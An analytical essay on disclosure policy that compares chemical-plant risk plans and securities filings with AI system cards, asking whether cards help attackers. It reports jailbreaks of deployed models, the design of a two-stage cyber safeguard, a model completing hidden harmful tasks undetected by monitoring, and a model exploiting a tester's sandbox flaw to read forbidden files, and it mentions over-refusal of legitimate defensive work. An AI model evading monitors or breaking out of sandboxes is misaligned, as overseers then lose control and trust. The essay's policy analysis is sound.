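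#### Where the SEC's review stood in late 2026

SEC chairman Paul Atkins opened a broad review of corporate disclosure in January 2026 and said the agency should reconsider its cyber requirements. The public had until 13 April to comment, according to DLA Piper's *SEC proposes comprehensive reform of Regulation S-K* (2026). The banks have a sympathetic audience, because Commissioner Hester Peirce, who voted against the rule in 2023, is now in the majority.

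In July the SEC's timetable listed October 2026 for a proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices", as Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) shows. The proposal that the SEC (2026) announced on 13 November concerned executive and director pay. Existing requirements remain in effect while the SEC takes comments, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), so the incident rule was still in force in early December, although its future looked doubtful.

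### The worst-case scenarios of chemical plants

The United States had a similar dispute over chemical plants in the 1990s, and in that case the people who argued for security won. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress wanted American communities to know what could go wrong nearby. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect a risk management plan from every site that held large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. About 15,000 sites had to file their first plans by June 1999.

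Each plan included a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the company assumed that its largest container emptied in ten minutes, in still weather that let the gas build up. It calculated how far a dangerous concentration would travel and counted the people living within that distance. The plan also had to describe more likely accidents.

The EPA intended to put the plans on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. In 1998 the EPA agreed to leave the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

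Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for at least a year. The act also ordered one study of the danger of posting the scenarios online and another of the safety benefits of publishing them. It required companies to summarise their scenarios for local people at public meetings.

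#### Two government studies with opposite emphases

In April 2000, the Justice Department concluded in a published assessment that putting the scenarios online would increase the risk of a deliberate chemical release. The main danger was that a searchable list would help attackers choose a target, since anyone in the world could anonymously compare thousands of sites and rank them by the number of people at risk.

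The department was predicting how criminals would behave, since the scenarios had never been online, but it could point to plots against similar sites. In 1997 members of a Ku Klux Klan group planned to blow up a natural gas plant in Texas, and in December 1999 the FBI arrested two men over a plan to attack large propane tanks near Sacramento. These cases show that extremists were interested in such targets and that plotters could choose one without the EPA's scenarios.

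A patient attacker could also have estimated the withheld figures in one plant's scenario from public information. The EPA published its method for calculating the distances, along with free software, the census showed how many people lived in an area, and the public parts of the plans listed the chemicals and their quantities. Doing this for 15,000 plants would have taken far more work in 2000, but a language model with the same data could probably do much of it today.

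The EPA carried out the other study and concluded that public disclosure would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents. It relied heavily on experience with similar laws, including the Toxics Release Inventory, a pollution register after whose introduction reported emissions fell. Neither study could directly measure the effect it examined, so Congress and the agencies had to weigh two forecasts.

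#### The reading rooms

In August 2000 the EPA and the Justice Department compromised by keeping the distances and population figures off the internet but making paper copies available in at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor had to show identification and sign in, and could take notes but not make copies. Each person could see the scenarios for up to ten sites a month anywhere in the country, as well as those affecting the area where they lived or worked.

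The limits on the reading rooms fit the Justice Department's concern about attackers ranking targets. A resident worried about one factory could still learn what harm it might cause, but nobody could easily copy the national list. The EPA also offered an online service that told people whether an address might be in a plant's danger zone, without revealing the distance. The reading rooms are an early example of giving different readers different access, an approach that could also suit some AI documents.

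As a precaution after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA removed the rest of the risk management plans from its website, although these did not contain the restricted figures.

### How much public data would help an attacker

Federal agencies withdrew many other maps and databases after September 2001, often without checking whether the information was available elsewhere. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined both the withdrawn data and the data that remained public. They identified 629 federal datasets that appeared to contain geographical information about important sites, such as power stations, dams and pipelines.

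RAND judged each kind of information by whether it would help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack, and whether the attacker could easily get it elsewhere. At most 37 datasets, fewer than 6% of the total, seemed useful. At most six, fewer than 1%, seemed both useful and hard to replace, and agencies had already withdrawn those from public view. RAND found no dataset that was essential to an attacker.

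The team explained that attackers can get information by visiting a site, buying commercial maps or reading trade publications, and can choose a different target if one proves difficult. To plan an attack, they mostly need current details of a site's layout and guards, which federal maps rarely contain.

The percentages are analysts' judgements about what attackers would want, and the team warned that some public data could still be dangerous. The percentages also describe geographical data, so they may not hold for security filings or AI documents. RAND's tests are easier to apply to other kinds of disclosure. A developer that wants to redact a passage from a safety framework could ask whether it would help an attacker and whether the attacker could find it elsewhere, then weigh the remaining risk against the passage's value to the public. SB 53 requires developers to justify their redactions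 but not to apply these tests.

### Actual attacks and the cost to residents

No publicly known attack on an American chemical plant has relied on a risk management plan. This is weak evidence on whether the worst-case figures needed restricting, because the restrictions might have worked. It is better evidence on whether publishing the rest of the plans helps attackers, because the rest was online until 2001, and in 2023 the Data Liberation Project, a journalism initiative, obtained the database again through a freedom of information request and published it without the restricted scenarios.

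A case in France suggests that attackers can get better information through their jobs than from published reports. In June 2015 Yassin Salhi murdered his employer and drove a van into gas cylinders at a chemical site near Lyon. He made deliveries there and had permission to enter. The French government later restricted online information about hazardous sites, but this would not have kept him out.

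Residents lost the ability to compare plants, which the Justice Department had feared terrorists would do. A town could not easily tell from the scenario for its local factory whether that factory was unusually dangerous, or whether similar factories elsewhere had found safer methods. Journalists and campaign groups had turned the pollution register into rankings that embarrassed companies, but they could not do the same with ten paper files a month. People who worked all day or lived far from a reading room had even less access.

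Officials and companies also used security to justify withholding simpler facts. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser company in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and reporters began asking the state where other companies stored dangerous chemicals. In 2014 the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that the state could withhold this information because of the risk of terrorism. When Hurricane Harvey flooded a plant owned by the chemical company Arkema in Crosby, Texas, in 2017, the company warned that its chemicals would catch fire but at first refused to publish an inventory, citing security. The authorities evacuated everyone within a mile and a half, and the chemicals did catch fire.

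## Whether system cards help attackers

A system card is more like a chemical plant's worst-case scenario than a notice about a software flaw. In it, the developer states how much harm its model could do, and anyone who reads several cards can rank the models by danger, much as the Justice Department feared terrorists would rank factories. But an attacker can usually open an account and test a model before choosing it, which he can't do with a chemical plant. The risk from a card therefore depends largely on what it adds to what he could learn by trying the model.

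### When publishing AI research helps misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Critics replied with arguments borrowed from computer security, saying that malicious people would build their own version anyway, that defenders needed the model to study it, and that secrecy would not protect anyone for long. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that holding the model back was pointless.

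Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether these arguments hold outside computer security. Their framework builds on Swire's and turns on three questions:

- **Would attackers find out anyway?** They might discover the same thing themselves or hear it from other attackers.
- **Can attackers use it?** They have to notice the publication and understand it. It may contain everything they need, or only a small part. Knowledge meant for defence can also help an attacker, as when the design of a detection system shows how to avoid detection.
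- **Can defenders respond?** This depends on whether a remedy exists, how many people will work on it and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. It also depends on whether the defenders knew about the problem already.

The first two questions imply that publication mostly helps people of moderate ability, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Beginners can't apply the knowledge, and the most capable attackers would have found it without help. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. Ready-made code helps weaker attackers, while a new scientific idea helps strong groups that could not quite have reached it alone.

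Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publishing, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want "rolled out across the whole field". A legislature makes this kind of decision when it writes a disclosure law, since a law such as SB 53 binds every large developer at once.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with misuse risks would make people less safe in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. The main reason was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched the way software can. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the habit of trusting a familiar voice.

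The conclusion applies only partly to system cards. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research, which may come with code or a trained model, while a card mostly reports results. Much of the danger described in today's cards also involves hacking, which exploits software flaws that somebody can fix, so the answer to the third question is better than it was for faked voices. The answer is worse for biological weapons, because some viruses have no vaccine. The framework also counts only effects on security, so it leaves out benefits such as holding a developer to its promises.

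### What two system cards tell an attacker

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1*, published on 1 September 2026, covers one model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is limited to people and organisations that Anthropic has checked. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model in the Midas Project's complaint, dates from February 2026. Both companies have released stronger models since.

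The table sorts the contents of the two cards by their use to an attacker and applies the three questions. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Information in the card | Could the attacker learn it by trying the model? | Can the attacker use it? | Can defenders respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous task is feasible | Yes for an open model, no for a restricted one | It saves wasted effort but gives no method | Yes, by patching faster and searching for their own flaws first |
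| Which model is best at it | Mostly, by testing several | Yes, if the best model is within reach | Yes, by using the same model |
| Which safeguards exist | Partly; a user sees a refusal but not what caused it | Only with a good deal of skill | Yes, the developer can change them for all users at once |
| Where safeguards are weak | Yes, with time and at the risk of losing the account | Yes, if the description is specific | Yes, if the developer fixes the weakness first |
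| How a test was done | No, but often from published papers | Rarely | They can check the developer's conclusions |

#### Feasible tasks

In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a set of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for the previous model, Mythos 5, and 131 for the cheaper Opus 5.

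A reader who takes only the number from this will think the model more dangerous than the test showed. The test left out several defences, including the sandbox that normally isolates a web page from the rest of the computer, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version. OpenAI gives similar warnings about its own results. Its simulated company networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and they contain less clutter than real ones, which makes the best route of attack easier to find. OpenAI also says that doing well on all three of its hacking tests is necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as High in cybersecurity.

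An attacker who tried Fable 5.1 would not discover what Mythos 5.1 can do, because most of Anthropic's products pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 was therefore almost exactly as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. Outsiders can therefore learn something from the card that they couldn't find out for themselves. The same was true in April 2026 of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model only Anthropic's partners could use.

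However, an attacker without access to the stronger model can do little with this knowledge, beyond expecting that a comparable model will one day be easier to get. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also advertised that Mythos 5 had "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world", so removing the test scores from the system card would not have kept this secret.

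Reports of failure may even put attackers off. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the account in Anthropic's November card of an exercise in which people used the newer Mythos 5.2 on a project involving bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report in the exercise had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic described the model's errors of judgement as "subtle yet pervasive". Someone who hoped to have a model design a weapon would learn that it speeds up reading and calculations but is bad at judging which ideas will work.

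#### The best model for the job

A system card's comparison of a new model with older ones can be more useful to an attacker than the new model's results alone. In a test on 228 open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 took complete control of a program's behaviour on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5. But the three models found flaws at similar rates, in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of attempts respectively. An attacker who only wanted to find flaws would have no reason to pay for the strongest model or steal access to it.

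Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of how far a model can get in attacking the engine that runs web pages in Chrome. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved a full attack in 222 of 410 runs of the same test, but cautions that its figures may not be comparable with results from other conditions. Someone using these numbers to choose between the two models could easily choose the wrong one.

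Attackers also care about how readily a model refuses. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, the model working as an agent refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. A criminal might well try it first, but the test left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products, so the ranking may not hold in practice. OpenAI gives a weaker hint by reporting that Astra handles adversarial requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that the older model is an easier target.

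Anyone can find this out by putting the same few requests to several models in an afternoon. The card saves the afternoon.

#### The safeguards

Anthropic describes its cybersecurity safeguard as having two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to hacking, and a second AI model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. Users who trigger the safeguard can see that they were blocked or that an older model answered, but not that there are two stages or what each one examines.

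Of all the information in the card, this is probably the hardest to get by trying the product. It is still of little use to most attackers, because they can know that a detector exists without knowing what sets it off. The few people skilled enough to exploit the design could also have read about it elsewhere, since Anthropic modelled the safeguard on methods it had already published.

OpenAI's public account of how it protects Astra is more general still. The company added stricter isolation, monitoring of how the model uses tools, and encryption of saved copies, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Knowing that a stolen copy would be encrypted is more likely to discourage a thief than to help him. But the monitoring, like Swire's hidden cameras, would lose some of its value if OpenAI published exactly what raises an alarm.

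Developers have to disclose some safeguards, because honest customers need to know what a product will refuse to do. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. A security team that didn't know this would waste time on refused requests.

#### Weak points

This part of a card has the most direct value to an attacker, and how much depends on how specific it is.

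Anthropic reports how often Fable 5.1 gives a harmless answer to a harmful request. The rate was 94.67% through the API with no added instructions, and 99.53% in the company's chat product, where standing instructions tell the model how to behave. An attacker learns from these figures that the API is the easier target, but not which requests worked. He could learn the same thing by sending a hundred requests, though Anthropic might notice and close his account. The API tests also left out the live monitoring that protects the real product.

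Other figures concern the company's own defences and can't be obtained from outside. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could carry out a hidden harmful task without the company's monitoring system noticing, and it succeeded in 22% of attempts in one setting and 13.9% in another. A spy who hoped to turn one of Anthropic's internal agents against the company would find these rates encouraging, but he couldn't learn from them how to evade the monitoring. Without them, no outsider could judge whether the monitoring was good enough.

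The results from outside testers are closer to reports of a software flaw. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working attacks out of Fable 5.1. It never got one from that model alone, though it reported partial results on some tasks. Another firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could use as a weapon. Anthropic concludes that getting past its safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and says it has found no method of the most severe kind, one that is easy to find and use and works on many tasks against a highly capable model.

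Anthropic also describes in general terms how the testers got their partial results. An attacker would probably turn to that passage first. The public has good reason to know how long skilled testers tried and how far they got, but much less reason to know their methods. If a developer publishes a method, it should fix the weakness first, as in coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

#### Test methods

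OpenAI says it reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering useful flaws, automating a whole attack, and working consistently enough to repeat the attack or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill. To test consistency, it used CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, on which GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, compared with 87% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems, and notes that web applications are a limited guide to overall risk.

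Criminals who run large attacks already know what such attacks require, so the analysis gives them little. The practical tips in these sections are also minor. For example, Anthropic found that telling Mythos 5.1 to keep trying after it had stopped early raised its average ExploitBench score from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Most people who have used a coding agent would have guessed that this helps.

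Publishing the questions from some tests, and not just the scores, could help attackers. OpenAI's hardest biology questions cover practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. The company wrote some of them with an outside firm and has never published them, partly because a model trained on the answers would get a meaningless score. Keeping them secret also protects the public.

### Evidence that attackers use system cards

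Published accounts of known AI misuse describe people using models, but don't connect the misuse with system cards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains members in jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, so that they can use AI to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. They write that Russian cybercriminals have also used jailbreaks. They don't suggest that either group learned anything from a developer's documents.

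The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November 2026 of "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the centre said that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Attackers who choose a model because it is cheap, or because they can buy access to it illegally, have little use for a ranking of the best ones. The person behind the August attacks on print-management software also used a cheap open-weight model.

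None of this is strong evidence that cards are harmless. AI companies learn about misuse mainly from what people type into their products. They can see a user ask for malware, but not whether he read a system card first. Police and security companies reconstruct attacks from computer logs, which show the tools an attacker used but seldom why he chose them. And if a card's main effect is to persuade someone that an attack is worth trying, that effect will leave no trace in the attack itself.

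Counting attacks before and after a card comes out wouldn't settle the matter either, because developers normally publish the card on the day they release the model, so any rise could be due to the model. The exceptions are more promising. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview while the public had no access to the model, so a jump in attempts to steal its partners' accounts in the following weeks would have been hard to attribute to the model. Press coverage could still have caused it. Forum posts and messages seized in criminal cases might be better evidence, because people sometimes explain in them why they chose a tool.

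#### Why trials with novices don't answer the question

Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous things are a poor guide to whether system cards help attackers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 beginners in a real laboratory. Help from AI models available in mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

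A trial like this compares people who have a model with people who don't, so it measures the effect of having the model. Even if the assisted group had done far better, that would not have shown that reading about the model helps anybody. A useless model's card could still be harmful, for instance if it included a detailed laboratory recipe from a test.

To measure the effect of system cards, researchers would have to offer all participants the same choice of models but give only half of them the cards. They could then see whether those with the cards chose a better model, got past more refusals or persisted longer. The tasks could be harmless ones that the models have instructions to refuse. This trial would be fairly cheap and would test most of the entries in the table above.

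### Governments as readers

Governments read system cards too, and some are among the most capable attackers. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, a state with a strong AI industry gains little from a card, because its own researchers can run the same tests and probably know people who have worked on the model. But they warn that the whole population of possible attackers matters, and most have far less talent and computing power. A government with a competent hacking unit but no advanced AI developers would fall in the Goldilocks zone, able to use a card's findings but unlikely to produce them itself.

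Such a government might learn from the Anthropic card that Mythos 5.1 was worth stealing, and that the public Fable 5.1 has the same weights with different safeguards. It might also conclude that it has a reason to use its own stock of secret software flaws soon, because they won't stay secret for long if defenders have a model that can find flaws in most of the open-source projects it examines. This is speculation, but it follows from the published scores, and an attacker couldn't infer it from the restricted version of the product.

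#### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind.

The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 doesn't appear to have caused their suspension. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a jailbreak prompted the controls. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the jailbreak "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", meaning it worked on a limited range of requests, and also say that the model's hacking ability reportedly prompted the suspension.

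The two explanations fit together, because a jailbreak matters much more when the model behind the safeguards is dangerous. Officials could have learned from the system card how dangerous Mythos 5 was, but they presumably had better sources, because Anthropic had arranged to release the model to selected defenders in collaboration with the US government.

The card stayed online during the suspension, so anyone could read about the models' capabilities during the nearly three weeks when the public could not use them. The government's order concerned access to the models, and officials may never have considered the card, so the fact that it stayed online doesn't show that they thought it harmless. Withdrawing it would have achieved little anyway, as copies were already in circulation.

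The episode did lead to more disclosure. Anthropic then opened a channel through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. It also published a scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the pressure on the company explains why it has no equally open channel for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons.

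### What defenders and buyers learn from the same pages

A fact in a system card that helps an attacker nearly always helps someone else, often more. One example is the finding that Opus 5 discovers flaws about as often as Mythos 5.1. A volunteer who maintains a small open-source program and has no access to Mythos 5.1 now knows that he can look for his own mistakes with a cheaper model and miss little. He also learns from the card that Fable 5.1 will help him examine his source code. An attacker learns that a cheaper model would work for him too, but the maintainer can fix each flaw permanently.

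The gap between 94.67% and 99.53% is a similar case. Companies that build products on the API start with the less protected version, and Anthropic urges them in the card to add their own safety instructions. A firm building a homework helper for teenagers needs to know about the gap more than an attacker does, since an attacker would discover it as soon as he started.

Customers also need to know where a model is overcautious. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less legitimate defensive work than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does. A hospital's security team could choose Opus 5 for that reason, even though it is weaker.

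Specialists outside the companies use the details in system cards to check the developers' claims. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) gathered all the public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking skills when few people could test the model. Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's November card and agreed with the company's decision on biological weapons, but objected to its conclusion that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Both analyses depended on cards that gave more than the company's verdicts.

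Cards also contain information a company might prefer to keep quiet. Anthropic confirmed in the September card that it now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's sandbox and read files it wasn't meant to reach. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, to add that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable. Regulators in California or Brussels could ask for such facts in confidence, but a cyber agency in a small country, or a bank deciding whether to let a model handle payments, usually has only the card.

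The strongest objection to this case is that many of the people a card could warn don't act on warnings. Shevlane and Dafoe's third question is whether defenders can respond. Defenders can respond to hacking by patching, but many organisations take months to do so. A hospital that is slow to install an urgent fix is unlikely to speed up because of a test score in a system card, though its software suppliers and the government agency that sets its security rules might act faster because of one.

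## How companies respond to hostile readers

Developers know that rivals, plaintiffs, campaigners and hackers read what they publish. They can black out sensitive passages, answer in generalities, publish less where the law allows, or ask a court to block the law. Each response also withholds information from the readers the legislature meant to help. Long before there were AI laws, accounting scholars explained why companies would want to withhold information.

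### Why a good company might stay silent

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a seller who can prove the quality of his goods may have to reveal it even if no law requires him to. If buyers assume that a seller who doesn't disclose quality has average goods, sellers with better goods will disclose. The average among the rest then falls, so the best of them disclose too, until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by disclosing.

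Real companies keep a great deal to themselves. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explained this by adding a cost of disclosing, such as the loss a company suffers when rivals learn something, called its proprietary cost. The version below is simpler than Verrecchia's, which used a bell-shaped range of values and investors who dislike risk.

Suppose that each company has a value v between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each company knows its own v, but investors know only the range. A company that discloses proves its value and pays a cost c, so investors value it at v − c. They value every company that doesn't disclose at the average value of all the companies that don't.

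If all companies worth less than some threshold t stay silent, their average value is t/2. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so:

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

A company therefore discloses only if its value v is more than twice the loss c that disclosure causes. With c = 0.2, companies worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and investors value each of them at 0.2. A company worth 0.5 gets 0.3 by disclosing, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. A company worth 0.3 would get only 0.1 by disclosing, so it stays silent.

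The chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom described stops early. When every company is silent, investors value each at 0.5, and only those worth more than 0.7 disclose. The average value of the silent companies then falls to 0.35, so those worth more than 0.55 disclose too, then those above 0.475, and so on down to 0.4.

| Cost of disclosing (c) | Companies that stay silent | Value investors give a silent company |
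|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, except the very worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | Those below 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Those below 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Those below 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

A company's silence is a very bad sign if disclosure would involve little expense or harm. Readers can infer much less when the expense or harm would be large, because good companies then stay silent too.

Companies that would have stayed silent still have a reason to withhold information when a law makes them disclose. If disclosure costs c = 0.2, a company worth 0.3 gets 0.1 by disclosing, instead of the 0.2 it got by staying silent. If it can satisfy the law with a document so general that rivals learn nothing, it avoids that cost, and readers group it with the other companies that did the same. The threshold is then 0.4 again, and companies below it publish vague documents instead of staying silent.

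Disclosure costs some AI developers more than others, whereas Verrecchia's model assumes the same cost for every company. Naming a dataset costs more if it contains pirated books, because authors may sue. When the companies with the most to hide also face the highest cost of disclosing, a company's silence is stronger evidence against it than the model implies.

### Redaction

American securities law offers the longest record of companies deleting passages from documents they must publish. Listed companies have to file their important contracts with the SEC as exhibits, and may remove details that would help competitors, such as prices or the terms of a licence.

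Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies in more competitive industries were more likely to redact their contracts, while companies raising long-term capital were less likely to. Shares of companies that redacted were also harder to trade and had a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which usually happens when investors fear that the other party knows more than they do.

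Redaction is also common when companies first sell shares to the public. Boone, Floros and Johnson (2016), in *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering*, found that almost 40% of these companies redacted something from their filings. Those that did tended to sell their shares at a larger discount to their first-day trading price.

Both studies fit the model. Companies redact where rivals are a greater threat, and investors penalize them financially for it. The penalty gives some assurance that redactions are honest, because a company with no secret to protect would lose money for nothing. But a company hiding bad news might also accept the penalty.

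Until April 2019, a company that wanted to keep parts of a filed contract confidential had to send SEC staff the full text and ask permission. Companies can now redact most exhibits without asking first, as long as they mark the gaps, though the staff can demand the full text afterwards. Under California's SB 53, developers similarly decide for themselves what to redact, explain why and keep the original.

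SB 53 requires only summaries, so developers seldom need to redact anything. They mostly leave sensitive details out, as OpenAI did with its biology test questions and Anthropic did with its outside testers' methods. Both omissions have an obvious security reason.

### Vague answers

Meta's descriptions of its training data became less specific within months. Its LLaMA paper of February 2023 listed each source and its size, including the Books3 collection that led authors to sue on 7 July. Meta released the next version eleven days after the lawsuit. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) described the training data as a new mix from publicly available sources that did not include data from Meta's own products, and named no datasets.

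The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the change. Meta must have written most of the paper before the authors sued, and it may already have seen the risk. Rivals were also publishing fewer details by then.

California's training data law, AB 2013, was supposed to set a minimum, but it allows answers that vary widely in usefulness. The answers in this table are illustrative.

| Topic in AB 2013 | An answer that gives little away | An answer an opponent could use |
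|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | "The public internet and commercial partners" | The name of a dataset or publisher |
| Number of data points | "Trillions" | A figure for each source |
| Copyrighted material | "Yes" | Which collections contain it |
| Bought or licensed data | "Some" | Who sold it |
| Cleaning and processing | "We removed duplicates and poor-quality text" | The rules for deciding what was poor |
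| Period of collection | "Since 2018, and continuing" | Dates for each dataset |

The published summaries are close to the middle column. OpenAI describes its training data in broad groups that cover all its systems together, so a reader can't tell which data went into which model. Popular AI reports that xAI also names broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. xAI's disclosure is part of its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, where someone looking for training data information might not think to check.

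Anthropic has also published a summary under the law. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had already described a similar mixture of public web pages, private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data generated inside the company. Developers published lists like these before any law required them, which suggests that they expect to lose almost nothing by doing so.

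A customer can learn a few useful things from these lists, such as whether a company trains on users' conversations. She can't compare the companies on much else, because none of the lists shows how much of the data came from each source.

### Publishing less

Companies can stop publishing facts that no disclosure law covers. OpenAI did this in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which left out the model's size, hardware and training method, and how the company had put together the training data. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Rivals would have gained from knowing the model's size, and a safety reason is plausible for some of the training methods, but OpenAI didn't say which reason applied to which omission.

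The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition by Wan and colleagues. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The 2025 edition added new, often harder questions and covered some companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Reports that companies prepared for the index team had probably raised the 2024 average. Still, a drop as large as Meta's is hard to explain by scoring alone.

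Fear of hostile readers is only one possible cause. Competition had become fiercer, and a company rushing to release a model may not want to spend time writing good documentation. The 2025 scores also predate California's laws, so they show what companies do when they can choose what to disclose. Wan and colleagues suggest that the large American developers scored in the middle because a very low score would embarrass them and a very high one would bring them little benefit. A company with those incentives will probably do what a disclosure law requires and little more.

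### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI went further than other companies and asked a court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It sued Attorney General Rob Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a limited summary of its training data as a precaution.

In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January, xAI asked the judge to suspend California's disclosure law during the case. It said that its summary revealed no trade secrets, but that California might find the summary insufficient and demand more. So the dispute is mainly about how much detail the state could ask for.

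Judge Jesus Bernal rejected California's argument that xAI had no right to sue because nobody had threatened it. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), he found a credible risk of enforcement because xAI had complied only in part and the state had declined to rule out action against it.

#### The trade secret claim

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this protection can cover trade secrets. Information is no longer a trade secret once the public learns it, so xAI argued that forced publication would destroy its property, and California offers no compensation.

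xAI identified three kinds of secret: where its data comes from, how much it has, and how it cleans the data. Its example concerned legal material. Most developers would think of collecting cases from court websites, but fewer might think of Justia, a free legal database, or the Government Publishing Office. If a rival learned that xAI used an unusual source, it could quickly go and get the same data. xAI called the law a "roadmap" for competitors and said that ordinary customers care how a model performs, not what went into it.

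The argument that disclosure helps competitors has some support. Companies read their rivals' filings, and gas drillers in Pennsylvania copied chemical mixtures after the state put them online. But xAI had to show that AB 2013 would reveal one of its own secrets, and its motion mostly described what AI companies do in general.

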